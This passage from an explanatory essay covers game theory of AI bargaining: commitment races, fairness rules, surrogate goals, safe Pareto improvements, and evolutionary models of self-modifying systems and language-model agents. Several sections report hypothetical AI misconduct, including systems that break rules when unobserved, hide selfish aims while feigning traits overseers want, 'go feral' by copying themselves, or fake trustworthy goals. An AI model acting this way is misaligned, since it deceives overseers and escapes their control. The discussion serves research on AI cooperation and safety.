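The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the two equal utility, because each could get at most 1. Setting u = 1 − u² gives u = (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618 for each.

| Solution | A's utility | B's utility | A's share | B's share |
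|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 0.577 | 0.667 | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 0.618 | 0.618 | 38.2% | 61.8% |

A does better under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and B under the Nash solution. If each insists on the solution that favours it, A demands 38.2% of the resource and B demands 66.7%, a total of 104.9%. Either could end the dispute by giving up less than 0.05 of utility, but each has committed to treating the other's demand as bullying.

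Their demands would have added up to exactly 100% if both had chosen the same solution, and to 95.1% if each had chosen the solution that favours the other. Only one of the four combinations leads to war, but it is the one that results when each side follows its self-interest and chooses the solution that favours itself.

### Would capable systems make this mistake?

Kokotajlo argues that the stakes justify much more thought about preventing such disasters, though he doesn't claim that they are the default outcome. One objection is that capable systems would see the disaster coming and choose better commitments. He replies that they will weigh the benefit of thinking longer, but that the benefit of committing early will push them to commit much sooner than would otherwise be best. The systems would do better as a group if they learned more first, but each one gains by committing while it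 still knows little. A system may therefore be less wise when it commits than people would expect.

Another objection is that threats and ruinous fights are rare among people today. Kokotajlo answers that AI systems could make more devastating commitments and prove more easily that they had made them, that some would be harder to retaliate against, and that reputation might restrain them less. People also make brutal threats in places where no authority can stop them. He is more sympathetic to the suggestion that a system foolish enough to rush into commitments would be too foolish to hurt anyone, but he wouldn't rely on it.

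Yudkowsky rejected the premise that a rational agent has to give in to a rival that has already committed. Suppose he and another agent are dividing $10, and he thinks $5 each is fair. If the other agent commits to demanding $6, he accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6. The other agent then gets slightly less than $5 on average, so it gains nothing by committing, however early it does so.

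A critic replied that the other agent may have committed before it knew about Yudkowsky's policy, because it expected its rivals to give in. If so, it was wrong about this rival but can no longer back down, and about one encounter in six leaves both with nothing. The policy removes the reason to commit against agents known to follow it, but it doesn't undo commitments others have already made.

Kokotajlo later became less pessimistic. He agreed that agents worth calling rational would probably handle these situations well, and he pointed out that bullying works better than making fair offers only if enough of the other agents are cowards. If a bully gets 80% from a coward and nothing from anyone else, while a fair offer gets 50% from everybody, bullying is better only when more than 62.5% of the others are cowards. He doubts that real agents will start out as narrow consequentialists, since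 whatever shaped them will probably have given them some defences against exploitation. Agents that understand the race also have a reason to stop being consequentialists. He thinks AI systems will most likely squabble, perhaps fight now and then, and eventually set up a stable government.

He still kept the problem among his top priorities. Developers might build narrow consequentialists without realising it, since textbooks define rationality roughly that way, or AI systems might learn from people how to respond to threats, which people often do badly.

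### Conditions and layers

The simplest remedy is a conditional commitment. Each system could demand 60% but back down if it finds that the other has made an incompatible commitment. However, DiGiovanni explains that if A's rivals can see that A will back down when they make high demands, they have a reason to make them. A and its rivals may therefore all prefer unconditional commitments.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025, proposes a more elaborate version for artificial superintelligences (ASI) so far apart that they can deal with each other only by simulating each other. Its main claim is that they are under no time pressure, because each system only has to commit before it looks at the other's commitment, and it can choose when to look. It can think for as long as it likes, commit to a claim close to an even split, and only then run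 the simulation. An intelligent rival will do the same, so their claims should nearly match.

When the systems' commitments don't quite match, the post adds layers of backup commitments. Suppose each system claims 51% of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, plus another half a point of the other's share for every point its own share ends up below 51%. Both end up with 47%, so a small overlap causes a small loss. If the claims leave part of the pie over, other backup commitments divide the remainder.

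The second layer of punishment is meant to deter greedy claims. If each system only cut the other back to 49%, a system could claim 70% at no risk, hoping to meet a rival that had asked for just 30%. With the second layer, a system that claims 70% against one that claims 51% ends up with 28%, and the other gets 9%.

But the losses grow quickly with the overlap. If both claim 60%, each is left with 20%, and if both claim two thirds, neither gets anything. The rule therefore works well only for systems that already have similar ideas about what is fair. It would help the two systems that disagree about the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions, since their demands overlap by less than 5% of the resource.

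The post's author soon found a more basic problem. Some agents might make themselves unable to negotiate. A system committed to refusing unfair demands could add an exception, yielding to any agent that did this without knowing about the exception. Yielding avoids a fight, and the exception can't have encouraged agents that didn't know about it. But if many systems add the exception, agents that make themselves unable to negotiate will win, as long as they do it without realising that they will. The race may then start again. The author concluded that commitment races might remain a serious problem and that the layers might only keep small overlaps from turning into disasters.

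A commenter had offered a different reason for optimism. Refusing an immovable agent punishes its earlier decision to become immovable, so fewer agents will make that decision if they expect to be refused. This is the same idea as Yudkowsky's policy on the $6 demand, and both deter only agents that consider how others will respond before they bind themselves.

### Commitments with a waiting period

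Another proposal is to make every commitment tentative for a fixed time. Suppose Alice and Bob are playing chicken. If they crash, each gets −100. If only one swerves, the swerver gets −20 and the other gets 10. Alice commits to driving straight, and a second later Bob does the same, before he has seen her commitment. If commitments were binding immediately, they would crash.

Under the proposed rules, commitments become final only after a minute. Before then, each player sends a shared system a sealed decision on whether to withdraw. Only the player who committed second can make that decision depend on the other's, so Bob writes that he will withdraw if Alice keeps her commitment. She does, and Bob swerves. The waiting period also gives them time to find a better deal. Bob could propose that they both stop, that he publicly call Alice the braver driver, and that he pay her 1. She would then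 get 11 instead of 10, and he would get −1 instead of −20.

This still rewards speed, because the player who commits first gets the better position. It also requires everyone to use a shared system that records the time of every commitment, and some way to discourage commitments made elsewhere. Self-modifying AI systems would be especially hard to hold to this, because one that can bind itself by editing its own code doesn't need the shared system. If it can prove the edit to its rivals, it has an advantage over those that wait.

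Kokotajlo has suggested a form of delay that a system could adopt alone. The system would commit not to think in detail about what hostile agents might do until it had worked out a good theory of bargaining. This would let it learn without exposing itself to their threats. But it would have to adopt the rule before it learned too much about its rivals. The April 2025 post raises the concern that a system might imagine a rival accurately by accident.

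### Accepting less than a fair deal

Yudkowsky set out a more general form of his policy for the $10 in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*. In his example, two agents, A and B, can read each other's code and play four rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. They get 12 each if they always cooperate and 8 each if they always defect. A thinks 12 each is fair, but B thinks the fair result is 11 for A and 13 for itself.

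If A accepted B's idea of a fair split, 11 for A and 13 for B, other agents would have a reason to adopt self-serving ideas of fairness. But A can safely accept 10 for itself and 11 for B, because B then gets less than the 12 it would have had by accepting A's standard. B can accept this too, because A gets less than the 11 that B considers fair. Both do better than they would by defecting, and neither profits from the disagreement. The rule is to accept an unfair bargain only if the other side also does worse than it would under the bargain you consider fair.

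In a reply, Stuart Armstrong proposed a simpler version in which each side gets what the other thinks it deserves. In Kokotajlo's example, A would get the 0.577 allowed under B's standard, and B would get the 0.618 allowed under A's. They would waste about 4.9% of the resource instead of going to war.

The simpler version's weakness is that a system loses nothing by adopting a more selfish standard of fairness, because its standard affects only what the other side gets. Yudkowsky's version fixes this by lowering the other side's payoff a little more with each step away from what the agent considers fair. An agent that considers 100 each fair might also accept 98 for itself and 99 for the other side, then 96 and 98, and so on.

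Yudkowsky's rule assumes that each agent already has an idea of a fair division, and he doesn't explain where it comes from. If the agents' ideas of fairness differ too much, both defect. Agents also have to adopt the rule before they commit to anything harsher. *Cooperative Oracles* later stated the rule formally by giving each player a "fair set" of outcomes in which it doesn't consider itself exploited.

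### Giving threats a harmless target

The remaining proposals assume that bargaining will sometimes fail and are meant to make failure less destructive. One proposal is surrogate goals. A surrogate goal is an extra goal that a system adopts so that others will threaten that goal instead of something the system really values. The paperclip maximiser that visibly learned to hate green paperclips did something similar. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named them in a 2017 blog post.

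Suppose A demands 20 from B and threatens to destroy equipment worth 50 to B if it refuses. A would lose 5 by carrying out the threat. B builds a successor that also wants no platinum spheres of one exact size to exist, and considers one such sphere as bad as losing 50. If A would lose only 4 by making a sphere, it will threaten to do that instead. The successor gives in just as often as B would have, so A extorts just as much. But if the successor refuses and A carries out its threat, B loses nothing it originally cared about.

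The surrogate goal doesn't protect B from extortion, and it works only if A believes that the successor really dreads platinum spheres. Also, if B decides how hard its successor should bargain after making threats harmless, it will be tempted to tell the successor never to give in. A can foresee this and keep threatening the equipment. DiGiovanni therefore thinks that surrogate goals may work only if a system adopts them before it makes any other bargaining commitments.

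### Safe Pareto improvements

A Pareto improvement is a change that leaves at least one party better off and nobody worse off. In 2021, Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced the idea of a safe Pareto improvement, a change in how agents bargain that leaves each of them at least as well off as they would have been without it, no matter how they would have bargained originally. Surrogate goals are roughly safe Pareto improvements.

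A Pareto improvement has to be safe because the agents may disagree about what would happen without it. In a game of chicken, the players could agree to toss a coin to decide who swerves. But if each expects the other to swerve anyway, both will think the coin toss leaves them worse off. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) avoids this problem by replacing the game with one that has the same structure and better payoffs.

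| What the players choose | Original payoffs | Replacement payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| A dares, B swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| A swerves, B dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

The extra value comes from B's option to concede, which gives A 8 and B nothing. B would never choose this by itself, but 8 is more than their combined payoff in any other outcome, so they agree to use the option and share the 8. For example, if A dares and B swerves in the replacement game, B actually concedes and A transfers 3 to B. If both dare, they randomize between a real crash and both swerving, with odds that give each an average of −2.

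Every replacement payoff is half the original plus 2.5, so the players have no reason to play differently. In the equilibrium where both choose at random, each player still dares one time in six, but its average payoff rises from about 2.7 to about 3.8.

It matters that all the payoffs change together. If the players reduced only the damage from a crash, from −9 to −2, each would dare 40% of the time. They would crash in 16% of encounters instead of about 3%, and each would average 2.2, less than in the original game. Making conflict less destructive can therefore leave everyone worse off if it encourages them to take more risks.

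Side payments alone couldn't produce a safe improvement in this game without the option to concede. Sauerberg and Oesterheld propose bringing in an outside bettor. The players agree never to crash. If both choose to dare, they take a peaceful outcome worth 6 in total and pay the bettor 24, so each still ends up with −9. The bettor will pay upfront for the chance of receiving that 24. A bettor who expects both players to dare once in 36 encounters should offer up to 2/3 per encounter, which the players share.

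DiGiovanni's agenda includes versions that fit AI systems more directly. Two systems could agree to bargain exactly as they would have anyway but, if they fail to reach a deal, to simulate the war and honour the result. This is similar to Powell's lottery with the same odds as a war. In another example, two systems are deciding whose values a joint successor should have. A demands 50%, while B demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if A refuses. Each could keep its demand but add that, if the other has made the same addition, both will attempt a takeover without doomsday devices, so that they would still fight but destroy less.

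### Why a system might refuse

An arrangement that benefits everyone if everyone adopts it may still be unattractive to each party alone. A might worry that B will make larger demands once B knows that failure is less dangerous. DiGiovanni suggests that A should take part only if doing so would not change B's demands. Even this may not be enough, because B might demand 60% from everyone in the expectation that most rivals will accept a safe improvement, when it would have demanded 50% had it known in advance that A would refuse.

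The parties also have to choose among many safe improvements, and each may prefer a different one, which brings back the original bargaining problem. Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested several methods on randomly generated games. Allowing side payments made safe improvements much more common but also tended to make agreeing on one harder.

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, study programs that renegotiate after a failed bargain. According to DiGiovanni's summary, under certain conditions each agent prefers to renegotiate and ends up no worse off than if it had fully conceded to the other's demands. The results assume that agents commit independently of each other, hold certain beliefs about rivals that refuse to renegotiate, and can verify how a rival's program would have responded to different commitments. The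 independence assumption is a problem for a commitment race, where each side tries to influence the other by moving first, but DiGiovanni reports unpublished work suggesting that the main argument may not need it.

DiGiovanni expects advanced AI systems to use safe improvements by default, but worries that they or their developers will rule them out by accident. A system that has unconditionally committed itself to a real war can't replace it with a simulated one. A sensible safety rule could cause the same problem. If a company forbade its AI system to change its own values without human approval, and a war between AI systems then killed everyone who could give it, the system could no longer adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests allowing a surrogate goal when the system can't consult anyone, but the company would have to write this exception into the rule before the war.

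## What does evolutionary theory predict for systems that change themselves?

A system that reasons well about conflict can still lose ground to systems that behave differently and spread faster. Evolutionary game theory studies this kind of competition by modeling a population in which strategies that earn more become more common, whether because their users have more offspring, others imitate them, or companies run more copies of them. Most agents in these models just follow a fixed rule, so the results depend on what an agent earns and how its rule spreads, not on how it thinks.

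### Hawks and doves

John Maynard Smith and George Price published the standard model of animal conflict, the hawk–dove game, in 1973. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002), two individuals meet over a resource worth V. A hawk attacks until it is injured or its opponent backs down. A dove retreats as soon as the other attacks, and two doves share the resource. When two hawks fight, each is equally likely to win the resource or to suffer an injury that sets it back by C. If V is 4 and C is 10, the first player's average payoffs are as follows.

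| | Meets a hawk | Meets a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −3 | 4 |
| Dove | 0 | 2 |

The payoffs have the same structure as the game of chicken, but individuals here don't choose their strategies. If a share h of the population are hawks, a hawk earns −3h + 4(1 − h) on average, or 4 − 7h, and a dove earns 2(1 − h). Hawks earn more than doves when h is below 0.4 and less when it is above, so the population settles at 40% hawks, which is V divided by C.

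At that point 16% of encounters are fights, and everyone averages 1.2. A population of doves would average 2, but the first hawk among them would earn 4, so hawks would spread. If injuries were four times as bad, hawks would fall to 10% of the population, only 1% of encounters would be fights, and the average would rise to 1.8. If an injury took away only 3, less than the prize is worth, hawks would do better than doves in any mixture and would replace them.

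So worse injuries make the population more peaceful in this model. This is only partly reassuring about powerful AI systems, because selection reduces aggression here by repeatedly hurting aggressive individuals while the rest of the population survives. A single war that destroyed every system would leave no survivors among which selection could favor the less aggressive.

### Strategies that resist invasion

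Maynard Smith's name for a strategy that can hold its place in a population is an evolutionarily stable strategy. Write π(x | y) for what strategy x earns against strategy y. A strategy σ is evolutionarily stable if, for every alternative μ, one of these is true:

- π(σ | σ) > π(μ | σ), so a rare newcomer does worse against the residents than they do against each other.
- π(σ | σ) = π(μ | σ) and π(σ | μ) > π(μ | μ), so the newcomer does equally well against residents, but the residents do better against newcomers than newcomers do against each other.

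Playing hawk 40% of the time passes the second test. Any newcomer averages 1.2 against a population that plays this way, the same as the residents do. But the 40% strategy does better against a pure hawk than another pure hawk does (−1.2 versus −3), and better against a pure dove than another pure dove does (2.8 versus 2).

Every evolutionarily stable strategy is a Nash equilibrium when everyone plays it, but some Nash equilibria aren't evolutionarily stable, and the difference matters for programs that can read each other's code. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, defection is evolutionarily stable, because a lone cooperator gets 0 against defectors, who get 1 from each other. In the program game, a population of DefectBots is in equilibrium but isn't stable. A CliqueBot, which cooperates only with exact copies of itself, gets 1 against a DefectBot, the same as another DefectBot would.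 Two CliqueBots get 3 from each other, so once a second one arrives, they spread. A population of CliqueBots is evolutionarily stable, because they get 3 from each other and any other program gets at most 1 from them.

FairBot, which cooperates with any program that it can prove will cooperate, is less secure. In a population of FairBots, a CooperateBot scores 3, the same as they do, so CooperateBots can slowly accumulate by chance. Once they make up more than half the population, a DefectBot averages more than 3 and can spread, at least for as long as the CooperateBots last. PrudentBot avoids this by exploiting CooperateBots. Exploiting harmless programs may therefore keep a cooperative population stable.

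Some games have no evolutionarily stable strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, each choice loses to another, and even mixing the three equally isn't evolutionarily stable. A population of self-modifying systems might similarly keep changing without settling into peace or war.

### When can cooperation evolve?

Without a special mechanism, selection eliminates cooperators from the one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Suppose half the population cooperates, with the usual payoffs. Cooperators average 1.5 and defectors 3. If each type grows in proportion to its payoff, cooperators fall to 33% of the population in the next generation, then 18%, then 6%. The average payoff also falls, from 2.25 towards 1. Tewolde and colleagues used a similar calculation to see which language models would spread.

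*Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nowak, 2006) reviews five mechanisms that can reverse this. In Nowak's model, a cooperator gives up c so that someone else gains b, and a defector gives nothing. Each mechanism works only if b is large enough relative to c. The last column shows what each mechanism requires when c = 1 and b = 4.

| Mechanism | Why cooperators do well | Condition | If b = 4 and c = 1 |
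|---|---|---|---|
| Kin selection | They help relatives, who probably share the gene for helping | r > c/b, where r is relatedness | r above 0.25 |
| Direct reciprocity | The same pair meets again | w > c/b, where w is the chance of another meeting | w above 0.25 |
| Indirect reciprocity | Others help those with a good reputation | q > c/b, where q is the chance of knowing a partner's reputation | q above 0.25 |
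| Network reciprocity | They cluster together and help each other | b/c > k, where k is the average number of neighbours | fewer than 4 neighbours |
| Group selection | Groups of cooperators grow and split faster | b/c > 1 + n/m, where n is the largest group size and m the number of groups | n less than 3 times m |

Kin selection seems to be the evolutionary theory that best fits AI systems that copy themselves. Human siblings have a relatedness (r) of one half and cousins one eighth, but exact copies have an r of 1, so they should help each other whenever the benefit to the recipient exceeds the helper's sacrifice. However, the copies have to share the rule for helping. Two copies of a model working for rival owners may share almost all their code and still have instructions to beat each other. A copy that rewrites its rule for helping no longer counts as a relative for this purpose, but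 it will keep receiving help until the others detect the change.

Self-modification could lower or raise q. Renaming lowers it, and if partners can identify a system only one time in five, q is 0.2 and the condition in the table fails. But a system that can show its code to a stranger offers better evidence than a reputation, even without a track record. This could bring q close to 1.

Network reciprocity seems less promising because an online agent may deal with thousands of others, which would make k far too high. Group selection could operate if companies ran many small teams of agents and copied the best ones. With 50 teams, b/c has to exceed only 1.2 if each team has up to 10 agents, but 21 if each has up to 1,000. However, in Nowak's model, whenever one group splits in two, another dies out. Group selection therefore produces cooperation within teams but doesn't promote peace between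 them, and the same is true of copies that help only other copies.

Direct reciprocity is the mechanism behind the repeated games discussed earlier, and its evolutionary version shows that cooperation is harder to start than to maintain. Reciprocators who are already common can resist defectors if w is above 0.25. For a single reciprocator to be more likely than chance to take over a finite population of defectors, w must be above 0.5, at least when selection is weak. When w is 0.8, reciprocators spread in a large population if they make up more than a twelfth of it, and decline if they make up less.

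Tit for tat can't correct an error, so one accidental defection between two players using it starts a long run of retaliation. Nowak describes a more generous version that forgives a defection with probability 1 − c/b, or 75% of the time in this example. Systems that rewrite their own code will introduce bugs, so they will probably need something more forgiving than tit for tat. Another strategy, win-stay, lose-shift, repeats its last move if that move did well and changes it otherwise. Tit for tat is good at starting cooperation among defectors, but win-stay, lose-shift is better at maintaining it, so a population may need a different strategy for each stage.

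### When visible goals survive

In the models discussed so far, selection acts directly on behaviour. In 1992, Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced the indirect evolutionary approach, in which selection acts on preferences. Each agent does what best serves its own preferences, but its material payoff determines whether it spreads. For instance, an agent might enjoy cooperating even though the enjoyment itself adds nothing to its material payoff. This approach is the closest counterpart in evolutionary theory to the question of why an AI system would change its goals to be trusted.

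Suppose some agents in a prisoner's dilemma prefer mutual cooperation to exploiting a cooperator. If all agents can see each other's preferences, these agents cooperate with each other and defect against selfish ones. When they make up a share x of the population, they earn 1 + 2x on average, while selfish agents earn 1, so they spread even if they start out rare. If preferences are hidden and these agents cooperate anyway, they earn 3x while selfish agents earn 1 + 4x, so selfish agents take over.

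In *Evolution of Preferences* (2007), Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya proved results of this kind for two-person games in general. When agents can observe each other's preferences, a stable outcome must be efficient. When they can't, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the game with material payoffs, and every strict equilibrium (one in which any player who deviates does worse) is stable. For outcomes in which nobody randomises, the first conclusion mostly holds when observation is almost perfect, and the second when it is almost absent.

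The one exception concerns bad equilibria, such as mutual defection in the stag hunt. Dekel and colleagues found that these can become unstable if agents have even a tiny chance of seeing each other's preferences. For example, if both sides see each other's preferences perfectly in one encounter out of a hundred, newcomers who cooperate only when they recognise each other lose nothing in the other ninety-nine. When they see that they have met a fellow newcomer, they get a payoff of 3 instead of 1.

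Pardo (2017), in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"*, showed that this depends on how accurately agents observe a partner's type. If the signal is almost uninformative, every strict equilibrium is stable, however often agents receive it, because most partners who look like newcomers are not. Suppose newcomers make up 1% of the population and a signal identifies each type correctly 60% of the time. A partner who looks like a newcomer then has only about a 1.5% chance of being one, and cooperating in the stag hunt is worthwhile only if that chance is above 50%.

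For AI systems, this suggests that occasionally inspecting a rival's goals in full could do more to start cooperation than always having a vague idea of them. But the theorems concern idealised agents with definite preferences, and current methods for reading a neural network's goals give something much closer to a vague idea.

Preferences may also affect whom an agent meets. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) argues that the indirect approach is incomplete because most of its models ignore this and match agents at random. If agents who like cooperating can seek each other out, they get 3 in every encounter, while selfish agents are left with each other and get 1. But agents can then gain a lot by looking like good partners.

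### Mimics

Suppose a population of sincere cooperators tests every partner and defects against any selfish mimic it catches. Like a DefectBot disguised as a CliqueBot, a mimic does better than a sincere cooperator if the test catches fewer than half of the mimics, and mimics then take over the entire population.

With a better test, the result depends on how common mimics already are. If the test catches 60% of mimics, sincere cooperators do better as long as mimics make up less than half of the population. If it catches 90%, sincere cooperators do better until mimics make up about 94%.

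If testing uses up resources, however, a test that works well can lead agents to stop using it. Suppose each test reduces an agent's payoff by 0.1. Without mimics, an agent that trusts everyone gets 3 and one that tests everyone gets 2.9, so testing declines and mimics can return. If the test catches 90% of mimics, testing becomes worthwhile again when they exceed about 11% of the population. Trust may therefore rise and fall repeatedly, and a large enough surge of mimics could end it permanently.

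Miller and colleagues imagine a similar contest between coalitions of superintelligent systems. As each system gets smarter, its allies expect it to find better ways of betraying them. It then has to use much of its new capacity to change its goals so that others will consider it trustworthy, "falsely or not". Miller and colleagues expect many systems to converge on goals that are easy to verify, which would favour simple goals over complicated ones, whatever goals the systems started with.

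### When hurting others helps

A strategy spreads if it does better than the population's average, so it can spread by lowering the average. Suppose an attack takes 1 point from the attacker and 3 from its victim, and the attacker gains nothing else. With only two systems, the attacker ends up 2 points ahead of its rival. With three, the other two lose 1.5 points on average, so the attacker ends up half a point ahead. With four, the others lose 1 point on average, the same as the attacker, so the attack gives it no relative advantage. In any larger population, the attacker falls behind the average because most of the benefit goes to bystanders.

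Selection for this kind of spite should therefore be strongest among a few close rivals, such as leading AI systems competing for the same contracts or computing power. It would be weak among millions of agents, unless one attack could harm all the others at once. An attack that took 3 from every rival would put the attacker ahead in a population of any size. Training that rewards agents for beating their opponents also selects for spite.

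Visible spite has another advantage. In the hawk–dove game, suppose others can see that an agent would rather fight than let a rival have anything. Ordinary agents will yield to it, since they get 0 by yielding and −3 by fighting. The spiteful agent then gets a hawk's payoffs, and its kind could grow to 40% of the population. By the theorem of Dekel and colleagues, that mixture can't be stable when preferences are fully visible. Visibility also helps newcomers who can replace the spiteful agents. Newcomers who share with each other, and otherwise play hawk 40% of the time, would get 1.2 from everyone else and 2 from their own kind.

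In *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton confirm that selection can favour preferences for reducing others' success as well as for increasing it. But they criticise the usual models for assuming that agents always play a Nash equilibrium under their own preferences. That assumption is especially doubtful for self-modifying systems, because a system that can adopt any program could behave exactly like a spiteful or generous agent without sharing that agent's preferences. Selection might therefore change the system's code but not its goals.

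### The argument from extreme competition

Competition might also change the goals themselves. Miller and colleagues think that systems would have to give up nearly all of their original goals in what they call a hyper-competitive environment, which has four characteristics:

1. Many systems compete for limited resources that they need to survive.
2. A system that is slightly less competitive than its neighbours dies.
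3. Every system has access to the same technology.
4. The systems don't coordinate to reduce competition among themselves.

In their example, each system meets a random partner every day in a game like the prisoner's dilemma. Two systems can reliably arrange to cooperate only if each shows that its goals favour cooperating with a partner whose goals do the same. Let p be the share of a system's utility function that it devotes to influencing others in this way, leaving 1 − p for its other goals. A higher p brings more resources. If 50% of Bill's concerns are about not betraying friends and 51% of Cindy's are, Cindy is the better ally, other things being equal. Bill has to match her to survive, then somebody else goes to 52%, and p approaches 1.

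One author teaches this with a story in which Lord Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain, destroys a starving city's food. He offers to free 70% of its people from the need to eat, choosing those who mutilate themselves the most. If the winners could expect a life much better than death, some of the losers would have mutilated themselves more. So nearly everyone either accepts death or mutilates themselves until life is barely better than death. Economists make the same argument about perfect competition, in which firms compete until none makes more profit than it could elsewhere.

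Self-modifying systems may not all end up with the same goals. Goals that work near a black hole may fail in the empty space between galaxies, although one set of goals could include instructions for both. Miller and colleagues also describe a version of the hawk–dove game in which the types are Aggressive and Passive utility functions. Each type does best when the other is common, so both persist. A former paperclip maximiser would probably still give paperclips some small weight, because it would have accepted only changes that it expected to produce more of them.

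Whether systems with nearly identical goals would stop fighting depends on what the goals refer to. Two systems that both want the universe full of paperclips have nothing to fight about, but if each wants its own survival, they can still compete for scarce resources. Competition for survival seems more likely to produce goals of the second kind. Systems with those goals would be dependable allies, but they would also be dangerous enemies when fighting helped them survive.

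The systems could escape by agreeing on a maximum value of p, much as Voldemort's victims could agree to limit their injuries. But a paperclip maximiser could secretly break such an agreement to please one neighbour, and Miller and colleagues don't predict whether it would hold. There is some tension in their argument, which requires systems to read each other's goals well enough to cooperate in pairs but not well enough to enforce a common limit. Both can be true, because a limit among thousands of systems is much harder to police than a deal between two. The fourth condition becomes less plausible, though, as the tools for verifying goals improve.

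The second and third conditions also look fragile. If one system keeps a discovery secret for even a short time, it may gain a large enough lead to keep its own goals. Extreme competition could then end with one system destroying all the others long before their goals had converged.

### Wild animals or domesticated ones?

In 2023, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks made a more familiar evolutionary argument, about how AI systems will treat people. Boudry and Friederich restate it in *The Selfish Machine?* before criticising it. The argument starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, some variants survive and multiply better than others, and offspring resemble their parents. None of these requires DNA. AI systems differ from one another, some find far more users than others, and developers build new versions from old ones.

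Hendrycks concludes that selection will shape AI systems and tend to make them selfish, meaning that they promote their own spread at others' expense, whether or not they intend to. Competing companies and governments will adopt whichever agents work best and give them more and more decisions. An agent willing to break a rule when unobserved has more options than one that never will, so it should usually perform better. AI generations can also be extremely short, which leaves little time to correct the trend. The mechanisms that support altruism in nature are unlikely to protect people, who are not the systems' kin and may eventually have little to offer in return. These mechanisms could still support altruism among the AI systems themselves.

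Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but think this proves very little, because dog breeding meets them too. Breeders have selected many dogs for meekness and obedience, and an aggressive dog is likely to leave no descendants. Domestic animals differ from wild ones in that people control their reproduction. People also still decide which AI systems to develop and release, even though AI now does much of the work. On this view, systems become dangerous in the way Hendrycks fears if they "go feral", copying themselves and competing for resources with nobody in charge. Boudry and Friederich agree with him that this would be a grave threat.

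They answer the worry about market competition by pointing to two other risky technologies. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers avoid airlines that crash and regulators punish carelessness. Nuclear power has also become safer. They concede that AI is harder to regulate, since it has many more uses and its designers understand it less well. But farmers bred crops for thousands of years without knowing about genes, and their selection was never blind, even though some of the crops were poisonous.

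Another objection is that a capable system could work out what its breeders want and pretend to have those traits. Boudry and Friederich reply that a system would need to be selfish already to do this, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. This answers the objection if selfishness arises only through natural selection, but it is less reassuring in practice. A system might acquire selfish aims another way, for example because staying in operation is useful for almost any goal, and then hide them.

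Domestication also does less to prevent conflict between AI systems than conflict with people. Boudry and Friederich themselves stress that a domesticated system need not be safe, and mention fighting dogs and military AI. Airline passengers care about crashes because they are on the plane, but the owner of a bargaining agent cares mainly about what it earns, and much of the harm from a fight may fall on somebody else. If every owner deliberately copies whichever bargaining agent has recently earned the most in encounters like the hawk–dove game, the population still moves towards 40% hawks, even though each choice is intelligent and each agent is obedient. The owners would have to coordinate their choices to get a more peaceful result.

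### What foresight changes

When a system redesigns itself, it acts as its own breeder. Boudry and Friederich see no reason to expect it to choose with less foresight than a human breeder. They ask why systems far more intelligent than people would submit to clumsy trial and error, and suggest that natural selection may be losing its importance on Earth altogether.

Foresight lets systems do several things that blind variation can't easily do. In the example where reciprocators can spread only once they exceed a twelfth of the population, random mutation has to produce that many by luck, but self-modifying systems could agree to switch together. They could also copy a good strategy directly from an unrelated rival, whereas a biological lineage mostly has to wait for useful mutations of its own. Boudry and Friederich note that such copying mixes lines of descent and makes the process less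 Darwinian. A system can also imagine a strategy's disastrous results and reject it before anyone dies from it.

Self-redesign also differs from natural selection because the system keeps whatever best serves its current goals, not whatever multiplies. A system whose goal is to make paperclips might knowingly choose a version of itself that spreads more slowly because that version makes better paperclips.

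None of this removes selection between systems. In the argument from extreme competition, each system changes its goals deliberately and knows exactly what it is giving up. The outcome still resembles that of blind selection, because any system that refuses to change disappears. Boudry and Friederich are right that a single dominant system, or a group that acts together, could direct its own evolution. But many rivals that can't hold one another to agreements may have no more control over the result than animals have over their own evolution, even if each rival plans well.

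How quickly this matters depends on the pace of growth. Suppose 99 of 100 equal systems keep goals that slow them down, while one drops every goal except growth and grows 10% a month relative to each of the others. If nobody interferes, it is larger than the other 99 combined after just over four years. But after two years it has only about 9% of the total, so the others have time to stop it if they notice and can agree on what to do.

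## What happens when language-model agents are selected or revise themselves?

A language model's strategy can be a few sentences of text or a short program, so researchers can easily copy and alter it. In some experiments, they evolve agents by making more copies of those that earn more. In others, a model reads a record of its own results and rewrites its instructions, which is closer to self-modification. In every case, the researchers fixed the agents' task, and no agent could give itself a new goal. These experiments can therefore show which strategies survive competition, but not whether a system would change its goals to win trust.

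### Strategies passed down over ten generations

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) reports an early experiment in which groups of 12 agents played a donor game. Each agent starts with 10 units. In each of 12 rounds, the agents meet in pairs, and one agent in each pair, the donor, can give some of its units to the other. The recipient gets twice the amount given up. No two agents meet more than once, so an agent can benefit from giving only through its reputation. The donor sees what the recipient gave when it was last a donor, what the agent that received that gift had given before, and so on for up to three steps.

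After 12 rounds, the six richest agents survive. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and write their own, and the game starts again. Vallinder and Hughes ran five trials of ten generations each for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o. Each population used only one model. All three models are now well out of date.

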